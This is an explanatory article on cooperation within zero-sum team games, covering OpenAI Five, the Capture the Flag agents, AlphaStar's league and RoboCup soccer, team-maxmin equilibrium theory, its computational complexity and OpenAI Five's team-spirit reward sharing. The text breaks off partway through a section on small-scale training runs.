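# Team-versus-team games: cooperation inside zero-sum competition in Dota 2, Capture the Flag, StarCraft II and RoboCup soccer

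## How a match can be cooperative within teams and zero-sum between them

In a team-versus-team game such as football, teammates win or lose together, and one side's gain is the other's loss. AI researchers use these games to train and test groups of agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which plays the five-against-five video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III Arena, and then built AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has held soccer tournaments for robots and simulated players since the 1990s. Unlike the others, AlphaStar plays alone, and it is included here only because of how it was trained.

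### The payoffs

A payoff is the number a player receives at the end of a game, for instance +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a team game, all members of a side receive the same payoff, and in a zero-sum game, all players' payoffs add up to zero. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a two-team zero-sum game as one in which teammates try to maximise a shared reward and the opposing team receives the negative of that reward.

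In a toy version of such a match, two attackers and two defenders each choose the left or right wing at the same time. The attackers score if they both choose the same wing and meet at most one defender there. A goal is worth +1 to each attacker and −1 to each defender, and a failed attack is worth the reverse. Each cell below gives the two attackers' payoffs, then the two defenders' payoffs.

| | Defenders both left | Defenders both right | Defenders split |
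|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers both left** | −1, −1 / +1, +1 | +1, +1 / −1, −1 | +1, +1 / −1, −1 |
| **Attackers both right** | +1, +1 / −1, −1 | −1, −1 / +1, +1 | +1, +1 / −1, −1 |
| **Attackers split** | −1, −1 / +1, +1 | −1, −1 / +1, +1 | −1, −1 / +1, +1 |

In every cell, the two attackers have the same number, as do the two defenders, and all four numbers add up to zero. Neither attacker can gain when the other loses, so they have nothing to bargain over and no reason to cheat each other.

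The attackers can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the defenders always split. "Both left" and "both right" are now equally good for the attackers, and neither can tell from the payoffs which one the other will choose. If each tosses a coin, they choose different wings half the time, and their average payoff falls from +1 to 0. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, traces a common mistake to this problem. Treating the pair as a single player who picks a joint action gives the right best value, but it discards the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will actually choose. The shortcut works for a central planner and fails for agents who learn separately. The attackers lack a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both of them use it.

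"Always left" also fails against defenders who watch and adapt. The attackers would have to vary the wing unpredictably but together, which game theorists call correlation.

Take the teammates away and what remains is a two-player zero-sum game such as chess or Go. This is the best-understood class, thanks to the minimax theorem. Write $p$ and $q$ for the two players' mixed strategies (probabilities over their possible moves) and $M$ for the table of the first player's payoffs. The lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first is then exactly the highest that the first can guarantee:

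$$V = \min_q \max_p \, p^\top M q = \max_p \min_q \, p^\top M q.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain value $V$ whatever the opponent does. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a player in such a game need not, in principle, adapt to anyone. Teammates do need to adapt to each other, because going left can be an excellent move or a useless one depending on what the partner does.

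Without opponents, a team game becomes a common-interest game, in which all players want the same outcome. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models, uses the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked as examples. The score in such a game reflects the group's own play, whereas winning a team-versus-team match also depends on the opponents, so a badly coordinated team can win against a worse one.

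In a mixed-motive game, players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when two people would both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. Fixed teams with a shared payoff remove that temptation between teammates. Researchers use the label inconsistently, however. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies two competing teams as a "mixed" setting because a match contains both cooperation and competition. The formula in *VS-Bench* requires payoffs that are neither identical nor zero-sum, which excludes a match like the one in the table. The narrower definition is more helpful here because it separates conflict between opponents from conflict between teammates.

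### How the agents learn

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five's policy as a neural network with about 159 million adjustable parameters that took in the history of observations and output a probability for each available action.

Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual target as the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

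In self-play, the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of roughly its own strength. A known drawback is that the agent may forget how to beat its older versions. In a team game, the agent's teammates are usually copies too, in which case it never plays with a partner whose habits differ from its own.

Reward shaping adds smaller rewards for events during a match, because the result arrives only once, after thousands of actions. In OpenAI Five, winning earned 5 points and each unit of gold earned 0.006. These training rewards are separate from the payoff of the match and can break its zero-sum structure, because two teams that gather gold without fighting would both be rewarded. To prevent this, OpenAI (2018) subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own. If every hero on both sides has just earned 1 point, every hero ends up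 with 0. Shaping can also make rewards unequal within a team, since the hero who picks up the gold may be the only one rewarded for it. OpenAI Five had a setting, "team spirit", that controlled how far teammates shared their rewards.

Credit assignment means working out which agent's action, at which moment, caused a good or bad result. This is already hard for one agent over a long game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a shared reward makes it harder, because each agent's contribution must also be separated from its teammates'. On a winning team, a player who stood idle all match receives the same +1 as the teammate whose play won it.

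Under partial observation, an agent perceives only part of the game's state and has to infer the rest from memory and context, so two teammates may know different things.

Under decentralised control, each agent chooses its own action from what it observes. In the video games that Li and colleagues review, the most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm may use information from every agent during training, but each agent acts only on its own observations during the match.

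### The four games

Dota 2 has five players a side, each controlling one "hero" with its own abilities. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a side wins by destroying the "ancient", the central building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which heroes collect gold and buy equipment that makes them stronger. Fog hides whatever is not near a team's own units and buildings, but teammates share their vision, so the five networks in OpenAI Five received almost identical observations. Human teams talk over headsets, whereas OpenAI reported in 2018 that its system had no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. The final version did share some information between the networks, though heroes could not send one another messages of their choosing. Berner and colleagues describe a "cross-hero pool" that took a quarter of each network's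 processed input, kept the largest value at each position across the five networks, and gave the result to all of them. The pool was meant to let each network respond to the few inputs that differed between heroes, such as the terrain nearby and the hero's own previous action. OpenAI restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed a few items.

In Capture the Flag, the side with more captures after five minutes wins. To make a capture, a player must touch the flag in the enemy base, carry it home and run into the home flag, which must be in its place. Tagging an opponent sends that opponent back to base after a delay and makes a flag carrier drop the flag. A team therefore has reason to attack and defend at once, and its two players can split those jobs. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki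 and colleagues, 2018) describes matches between teams of two agents and teams of two people on randomly generated maps. Each agent received only the image from its own first-person view and the game points it had earned. It could not see its teammate's view or communicate outside the game, so it could learn what its partner was doing only by watching or from the on-screen status display. Of the three video games, Capture the Flag comes closest to having two separate decision-makers on one side.

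StarCraft II is a war game in which economy matters as much as fighting. Players gather resources, construct buildings, produce units and scout the opponent, and a player who loses all their buildings loses the game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar to play one-against-one, without teammates, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A single network gives orders to whichever of its units it selects, and there may be hundreds of them. It can therefore time an attack that looks like teamwork without one agent having to predict what another will do.

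AlphaStar is relevant here because of its league, a population of agents that played one another during training. Some of these agents, called exploiters, were trained to beat particular opponents so that the main agents would learn to fix their weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. The comparison fairly describes what the league does for the main agents, but it fits the exploiters themselves less well. They train to win their matches, as the other agents do, and they help because of how the designers chose their opponents.

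RoboCup soccer has several leagues with different rules, but in all of them the side with more goals wins. In the 3D simulation league, under the 2026 rules from RoboCup (2026), seven simulated robots a side play two five-minute halves. The players' programs may communicate only through a "say" command, which carries at most 10 bytes, or roughly ten letters, and which only nearby players may hear. Physical humanoid robots compete in the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League, which merged two older leagues and held its first tournament in the summer of 2026. Most matches that year had three robots a side and some had five, according to *Change Log 2026* (2026), the release notes of the team B-Human. The robots perceive the field through their own sensors and act without a human operator. RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) allows each team 12,000 messages a game of up to 512 bytes each, so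 a robot can tell its teammates where it thinks the ball is. Programmers can also settle much of the coordination before kick-off, and UT Austin (2026) says that its team coded the coordination between robots in advance, though not as a fixed script.

### What a win leaves open

A victory on its own is weak evidence of whether teammates can cooperate, with whom, and under what conditions. A team may win because its members react faster or aim better than their opponents, even if they cooperate less well.

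Even where the coordination is real, it may work only between players who trained together. In the example of the two attackers facing defenders who split, a pair that trained together and settled on the left wing scores every time, as does a pair from a separate training run that settled on the right. If the pairs swap one player, both new pairs fail every time, even though every player always scored with their original partner. This concern is strong for OpenAI Five, because identical copies of one network controlled all five heroes. It is weaker for the Capture the Flag agents, which trained with changing partners.

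Hughes and colleagues point out that fixed teams, as in soccer or Dota 2, face a coordination problem inside the team but no problem of team formation. These games therefore never test whether agents can choose their allies or judge whether to trust them. Because AlphaStar plays alone, the question for it is whether a population of training partners can make a single player harder to beat.

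## What game theory proves about teams facing an opponent

Two attackers facing watchful defenders need to choose a wing unpredictably but still choose the same one. Game theorists have worked out how much a team loses when it can't do this, and how hard it is to find the team's best strategy. Many of their results concern a team against a single opponent, so suppose one defender guards two wings, A and B. All three players pick a wing at the same time. The team scores 1 if the attackers pick the same wing and the defender picks the other, and 0 otherwise. The defender's score is the negative of the team's.

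### Separate coins and a shared coin

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), von Stengel and Koller introduced the standard description of the best a team can do when its members randomise separately. The teammates may agree on their probabilities in advance, but each then draws an action alone, and nothing links the draws. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, these separate mixed strategies give the team the highest average payoff it can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the strategies and replies as well as possible:

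$$V_{\text{separate}} = \max_{x_1, x_2} \, \min_{z} \, U(x_1, x_2, z).$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the teammates' mixed strategies, $z$ is the opponent's, and $U$ is the team's average score.

In the A/B game, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two teammates pick A. If the opponent picks B, the team scores when both teammates pick A, which happens with probability $pq$. If the opponent picks A, the team scores with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. The opponent will make whichever pick gives the team the lower probability of scoring. The product of the two probabilities is $p(1-p) \cdot q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16 because $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ are each at most 1/4. The lower probability is therefore at most 1/4, and the team reaches 1/4 when both teammates toss fair coins.

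If the teammates flip separate fair coins, they match half the time, and the opponent guesses the matched option in half of those cases, so the team scores 25% of the time. They could match more often by both choosing A more often, but that would make them predictable. If each picks A with probability 0.9, they match 82% of the time, but the opponent picks A, so the team scores only when both pick B, which happens 1% of the time.

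If the teammates can both see a fair coin toss that is hidden from the opponent, they can both pick A on heads and B on tails. Their choices then always match, and whatever the opponent does, it picks the same option as them half the time, so the team scores 1/2 on average. The team cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who chooses by tossing its own fair coin will pick the same option as even a perfectly matched pair half the time.

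In a team-maxmin equilibrium with a correlation device, teammates draw up a list of joint plans before play, each fixing what every teammate will do in every situation, then pick one at random and follow it. In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2017) defined this equilibrium for games with many moves. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018) developed it further in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*. In the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) pictures the plans as sealed envelopes. He points out that the teammates need not talk just before the game, since they can use a common clock to seed the same random number generator and so pick the same envelope.

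So far the team has committed first. Suppose instead that the opponent must announce a mixed strategy and the teammates choose after hearing it. The opponent's best announcement is 50-50, because any lean towards one option lets the team profit from the other. Against 50-50, both teammates can simply pick A every time and score 1/2 on average, with no coin at all. Hence

$$\max_{p,q} \, \min_{z} \, U = \tfrac{1}{4} \quad < \quad \tfrac{1}{2} = \min_{z} \, \max_{p,q} \, U.$$

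In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem makes these two numbers equal, so it does not matter who commits first. The theorem fails for a team whose members cannot correlate their actions, so the game no longer has a single value. Farina proves the same 1/4 and 1/2 for a game with three pennies in which the team scores if all three match. This is the A/B game with the opponent's labels swapped. If the team has its shared coin, the theorem holds again, and the value is 1/2 whichever side commits first.

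### Equilibria of unequal value

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all such equilibria are worth the same to a given player, so it does not matter which one a player finds. When a team faces an opponent, equilibria can differ in value. Suppose that all three players in the A/B game pick A. The team scores 0, so the opponent has no reason to change, and a teammate who switches to B alone breaks the match and still scores 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is all three picking B. Both are worth 0 to the team, while the equilibrium in which each player flips a fair coin is worth 1/4.

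Von Stengel and Koller showed that the team-maxmin equilibrium is always the best Nash equilibrium for the team. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) built on this result in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, proving that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team, even with two teammates, two actions each and payoffs of only 0 and 1. Players who improve their strategies one at a time may therefore have no reason to leave a poor equilibrium.

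Even in the best equilibrium, teammates can sometimes gain by changing their strategies together. When all three players toss fair coins, neither teammate can improve alone, but if both switched to A they would score 1/2 until the opponent noticed. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, prefer the correlated version for this reason, since it also rules out profitable changes by the whole team at once.

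### What correlation and communication are worth

The shared coin doubled the team's guarantee in the A/B game. For larger games, Basilico and colleagues defined the "price of uncorrelation" as the team's value with correlation divided by its value without, after rescaling payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. They proved that with $n$ players, including the opponent, and $m$ actions each, this ratio is at most $m^{n-2}$, and that some games reach this limit. The A/B game with five teammates is one of them. If all five must match each other and differ from the opponent, separate coins guarantee only 1/32, while a shared coin guarantees 1/2, which is 16 times as much.

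A shared coin, however, cannot pass information between teammates. A scout could join the original pair as a third teammate who sees the opponent's choice but takes no other part. If the scout can send a private message, the other two always pick the right option and the team scores 1 every time. Celli and Gatti used games of this kind to distinguish three levels of communication between teammates. Their values for the scout game appear below, with the general properties Farina lists for each case.

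| What the teammates have | Team's guarantee in the A/B game with a scout | Does the minimax theorem hold? | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate randomness only | 1/4 | Not in general | Very hard |
| A joint random plan agreed beforehand | 1/2 | Yes | Sometimes hard |
| Private messages throughout the game | 1 | Yes | Possible in polynomial time |

More communication makes a team stronger and its best strategy easier to compute. Although a team that can talk has more strategies to choose from, its members can share what they know, so they avoid the difficulty of coordinating without that information.

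These ratios are worst cases, and the games that reach them consist only of matching and guessing. Celli and Gatti solved randomly generated games and found that teams lost extremely little by being unable to communicate. Random games also differ from Dota 2, but the result is a good reason not to treat the factor of 16 as an estimate for any real five-player game.

### Why a team is not one player with several bodies

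A team can be treated as a single player if its members can exchange unlimited private messages. Without such messages, that player would have to forget things. Carminati and colleagues formalize this with a "coordinator" who makes every decision for the team but, when acting for a given teammate, has only that teammate's information. In a card game, for example, the coordinator sees a card while acting for the teammate who holds it, then forgets it when acting for another. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Conversely, every two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall can be rewritten as a game between two teams.

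Under Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall does no worse by randomising afresh at each decision than by drawing a complete plan at random before the game. The theorem doesn't cover players who forget, and they can do much worse by randomising afresh. In the A/B game, randomising afresh means using separate coins, which yields 1/4, and drawing a complete plan means using the shared coin, which yields 1/2.

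A second example from Carminati and colleagues adds private information. Only the first teammate sees a randomly chosen bit, 0 or 1, and then publicly announces 0 or 1. The second teammate and the opponent both guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the second teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. An honest announcement helps the opponent as much as it helps the partner. If the teammates randomise separately, their average payoff is at most −1/2, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

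If the teammates toss a coin beforehand and hide the result from their opponent, they can agree that heads means "tell the truth" and tails means "tell the opposite". The partner then decodes the bit every time, while the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and guesses right half the time. The team's average payoff rises to 0. Anything teammates do in view of their opponents, such as a bid in bridge or a run down the wing in soccer, can in principle work as a coded message if the team agreed on the code in advance and kept it secret.

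### How hard good team play is to compute

When teammates randomise separately, the team's score depends on products of their probabilities, such as $pq$, so the average of two good strategies can be bad. "Both always A" and "both always B" are each perfectly coordinated, but halfway between them, where each teammate tosses a fair coin, the teammates fail to match half the time. Methods that assume otherwise therefore do not work. Even with only two teammates, the optimal probabilities may be irrational numbers, as Basilico and colleagues confirmed when they repaired an earlier proof. Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the game's size). *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) notes that the problem is already intractable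 with three players.

If teammates choose a joint plan at random, the problem becomes mathematically well behaved again, because a mixture of two plans is also a valid strategy. The difficulty is now the number of plans, since five teammates with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions for a single decision, and a plan must cover every situation in the game. Finding the best correlated strategy is also NP-hard.

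Several algorithms make the problem manageable in smaller games. Fictitious team-play, introduced by Farina and colleagues in 2018, converges to an optimal coordinated strategy for a team facing one opponent. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) reports a method roughly a thousand times faster than the previous best. *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (Zhang and Sandholm) identifies families of team games that an algorithm can provably solve efficiently, such as those where teammates know nearly the same things about the other side's moves.

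Carminati and colleagues put a number on this difference. They convert the forgetful coordinator's problem into one with perfect recall by tracking what the whole team knows in common. The size of the resulting representation is at most about

$$|H| \, (b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of positions in the game, $b$ is the largest number of actions at any decision, and $k$ measures how much the teammates' private information differs. With two actions per decision, each extra unit of $k$ multiplies the bound by three. They also show, under standard assumptions, that no method can do much better in general. Teammates who see nearly the same things are cheap to coordinate, and teammates with many separate secrets are not.

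### From one opponent to two

A less ambitious aim is to find any Nash equilibrium, good or bad, for players who randomise separately. How hard this is depends on the number of players on each side.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game is easy with one player on each side. For a team against one opponent, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, proved that the problem is complete for a class called CLS, or continuous local search. It is therefore as hard as any problem in that class, which also includes finding a point where gradient descent stops. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, showed that this holds even for a team of two. The problem is hard only when extreme precision is required,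 and an algorithm can find an equilibrium with a moderately small error in a reasonable time.

That way out no longer works when the opponent also has a teammate. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in two-against-two games is complete for PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria in arbitrary games, even when only moderate precision is required. In this worst-case sense, giving teammates the same payoff and making the two sides strict enemies does not make the problem easier. The result leaves open whether a fast algorithm could get within some fixed error, say 1% of the stakes, in every such game.

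Interaction among the opponents makes an equilibrium harder to find. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) covers games built from pairwise interactions in which the members of one side do not directly affect one another. For these games, the problem is again in CLS, and a simple gradient method finds an approximate equilibrium.

These results all cover single-shot games. A Markov game is closer to a video game, because it moves through a series of states and each action affects the reward and the next state. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria when a team faces one opponent in such a game. In each round, every teammate independently makes a small improvement to its own policy, and the opponent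 then switches to its best reply. After many rounds, a final calculation finds the opponent's equilibrium policy. The running time depends on the sum of the teammates' action counts rather than their product, which for five players with ten actions each means 50 instead of 100,000.

This result is encouraging for decentralised learning, but the algorithm needs a finite set of states small enough to work through, which rules out anything like Dota 2. It also guarantees only some Nash equilibrium, which could be as poor as the one in which all three players pick A.

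### What carries over to self-play

The case for self-play in two-player zero-sum games rests partly on a simple identity. A player's regret after $T$ games is the extra payoff that the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two players' regrets, then

$$\text{distance from equilibrium} = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T},$$

where the distance is the total amount the two players could gain by replying perfectly to each other's average strategy. Any learning method whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ will therefore bring the average strategies to an equilibrium.

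When teammates learn separately, averaging each one's play over time destroys their coordination. If a pair plays "both A" in odd-numbered games and "both B" in even-numbered ones, their choices match every time, as if they shared a coin. But each teammate's own average is 50-50, so if each follows that average, they are back to flipping separate coins and can guarantee only 1/4. The identity still holds if the pair learns and stores joint plans as a single coordinator, but the number of plans is enormous.

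Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2021), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, built a small game in which separate learning fails. They cite Capture the Flag and StarCraft among the reasons to study two-team zero-sum games. In their game, two teams of two play matching pennies, and each player shows heads or tails. If teammates make the same choice on both teams, one team wins 1 from the other, and the winner depends on whether the two teams' choices match. If teammates make the same choice on only one team, that team wins a smaller amount. If they do so on neither team, nobody wins anything. The only equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins.

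Researchers tested gradient descent-ascent, in which every player repeatedly adjusts its probabilities in the direction that currently raises its payoff, and three refinements of it, on a game where players choose heads or tails. With small steps and a random starting point, the probability that any of the four methods converges is zero. If one player leans slightly towards heads, its teammate gains by leaning the same way, which strengthens the first player's reason to lean, and the pair moves away from 50-50. In a variant of the game, even the long-run averages settled on points that were not equilibria. The researchers also proposed a modified method that converges under certain conditions if it starts close enough to an equilibrium.

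Anagnostides and colleagues proved a broader limit in 2025. In symmetric games, no procedure in which both sides run the same learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in polynomial time, unless every problem in PPAD can also be solved in polynomial time. The simplest form of self-play is such a procedure. The proof's construction includes games of three against three.

Training can also converge to the wrong solution. In *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023), Xu, Liang and colleagues describe a simple team game in which self-play is very likely to miss the "global" equilibrium, which neither team can improve on even by changing all its members' strategies together. One remedy is to train each team jointly against a growing collection of opponents. This keeps the two-player guarantee but requires repeatedly training new joint policies from scratch, which is infeasible for large teams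 if applied directly, according to *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024). As a compromise, Xu and colleagues propose training a main policy both by self-play and against a separate population trained only to beat the main policy's past versions. This method found the global equilibrium in small matrix games where self-play did not.

Unlike the team games, AlphaStar's matches are one against one, so the minimax theorem applies to them and there are no teammates who must randomise together. The fictitious self-play in its league descends from methods with guarantees for two-player games, although those guarantees assume far more exact learning than a neural network provides.

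### What the theory does not explain

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by self-play and beat the world champions. The theory gave no reason to expect this, because its guarantees don't cover games of five against five.

Hardness theorems are compatible with strong play in Dota 2, because they only rule out a fast method that works for every game in a class, and Dota 2 may be one of the easier games. Winning also requires much less than finding an equilibrium, since a team only has to beat the people it meets, who are imperfect and have coordination problems of their own. A learning process that never converges may still produce many strong strategies.

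The theory suggests a possible explanation for Dota 2, where teammates share their vision and so differ little in their private information. Carminati and colleagues found coordination easy to compute under this condition. OpenAI Five's identical networks may have brought it closer still to the single coordinator. Capture the Flag fits this explanation less well, since each agent saw only its own view and the agents still learned to win. Correlated randomness may add little in these games, as it would if speed and aim decide most encounters, but that is a guess. Nobody can check these explanations against the theorems, which apply to games small enough to write down in full, because Dota 2 is too large.

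## Training experiments: shared reward in OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five by self-play, although no theorem guarantees that self-play works for two teams of five. It also had to decide which heroes should receive a reward when something good happened. A hero rewarded only for its own gold and survival may neglect the team. If all five heroes always receive the same reward, each will struggle to learn which of its own actions helped. OpenAI began with mostly individual rewards and shared them more as training went on.

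### Self-play

The network started from random parameters and learned without recordings of human games. In 80% of training games, the current version controlled all ten heroes. In the other 20%, it played against an older version. OpenAI included these games to prevent "strategy collapse", its term for the forgetting that self-play can cause.

Berner and colleagues chose the older opponents by a score. Every ten iterations of training, the current network joined the pool of past versions with a score equal to the highest already there. The probability $p_i$ of playing against version $i$ was proportional to $e^{q_i}$, where $q_i$ was its score. If the current network beat version $i$, the score fell:

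$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of versions in the pool. If the old version won, its score stayed the same. Opponents that had become easy therefore turned up less and less often.

Both sides played randomly selected heroes in each game, so the network learned to play alongside many combinations of abilities, but never with teammates whose habits differed from its own.

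The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares the reward that follows an action with the reward the network predicted. It makes the action more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The training machines processed about half a minute of play at a time and used a prediction of future reward in place of the rest of the match.

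OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months, and had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation when it played the world champions. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The 770 figure covers only the machines that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. During those ten months, the engineers changed the network or the game more than twenty times without restarting training. They then trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final set-up. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun needed two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

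### Points for one hero and points for all

OpenAI's staff chose the shaped rewards at the start of the project using their own knowledge of Dota 2 and changed them little afterwards. The main ones are below.

| Event | Points | Who earns them before any sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on the tower | All five heroes |
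| Taking the Aegis, a prize for killing the monster Roshan | 5 | All five heroes |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero who gains it |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Standing in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

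The −0.6 penalty for a kill slightly reduces the large reward from the gold and experience that the kill brings. For buildings, two-thirds of the reward is given gradually as the building loses health and one-third when it is destroyed.

Heroes become so powerful late in a game that, without a correction, late events would dominate the training signal. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. After half an hour, the reward for destroying a tower was about a fifth of its value at the start.

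Rewards for objectives that decide the match already go to the whole team, while rewards for growing stronger and staying alive go to a single hero. The team spirit parameter sets how much of those individual rewards is shared with teammates.

### From individual points to a team reward

Let $\rho_i$ be what hero $i$ has earned and $\bar\rho$ the average over the five heroes on its side. With team spirit $\tau$, the hero's reward becomes

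$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn 0, so the average is 0.2. At $\tau = 0.5$, the earner gets $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and each teammate gets $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The five rewards still add up to 1, as they do for every value of $\tau$, because team spirit only redistributes points within the team.

OpenAI then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If the opposing team had earned nothing in the meantime, this left each hero's reward unchanged.

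| Team spirit | Hero who earned the point | Each teammate | Each enemy | Sum over all ten heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

OpenAI said it used the subtraction to "prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". One such situation would be both teams gathering gold without fighting. With the subtraction, if each of the ten heroes collects 100 gold, every hero's reward is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

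Gold is still worth collecting, because a team that stopped would fall behind. The subtraction also gives heroes a reason to interfere with the enemy, because when one enemy hero gains 100 gold, the enemy team's average reward rises by 0.12 and the reward of every hero on the other side falls by 0.12.

The rewards cancel for each team as a whole, but not always for each hero. Suppose one hero on each side collects all 500 of its team's gold, which is worth 3 points. With team spirit at $\tau = 0$, each collector ends up with $3 - 0.6 = 2.4$ and each teammate with −0.6. Every hero ends up with 0 only at $\tau = 1$. The subtraction makes the rewards zero-sum between the teams, while higher team spirit reduces conflict within them.

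### Why sharing started low

How much conflict remains inside a team follows from the formula. Suppose a hero can give up $c$ points so that its teammates gain $b$ points between them. Its own reward changes by

$$-(1-\tau)c + \tau\,\frac{b-c}{5},$$

which is positive only if $b > c(5/\tau - 4)$. At $\tau = 1$, the sacrifice pays whenever the team gains more than the hero loses. At 0.8 the teammates must gain more than 2.25 times what the hero gives up, at 0.5 more than 6 times, and at 0.3 almost 13 times. This counts only the immediate points. A hero may still learn to make a sacrifice at low team spirit if it leads to a tower or a win later on.

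Economists call a similar problem moral hazard in teams. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) follows the economist Holmström in describing how an agent may refuse an effort whose benefit to the team exceeds the burden on the agent, because the agent bears the whole burden and receives only part of the benefit. Team spirit shares losses as well as gains. At $\tau = 1$, a death subtracts 0.2 points from the reward of each of the five heroes, whoever dies, so no hero has a reason to save itself when doing so would hurt the team.

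Full sharing removes the conflict but makes credit assignment harder. At $\tau = 1$, if a hero wanders uselessly while a teammate wins a fight, the learning algorithm makes the wandering more likely. Such accidents average out over many games, but early in training they obscure the useful signal. Berner and colleagues found that lower team spirit made the updates less noisy, so each hero got clearer feedback while learning to move and fight.

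OpenAI wrote that it ultimately cared about $\tau = 1$, because it wanted actions that serve the whole team, and it used lower values as a step towards that. In 2018, it described raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1, and the later paper lists a rise from 0.3 to 1.0 for the full run.

The team also briefly tried picking one of four team-spirit values at random for each game and telling the network which one applied. They hoped that mixing selfless and selfish games would produce more varied play, but soon decided it was not helping and dropped the idea.

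### What the small-scale runs showed

Repeating the full training run with several values of team spirit would have cost too much, so Berner and colleagues compared runs that lasted about a week and used an eighth of Rerun's batch size (the amount of game data in each update). They measured progress in TrueSkill, which estimates skill from match results. On their scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. An agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

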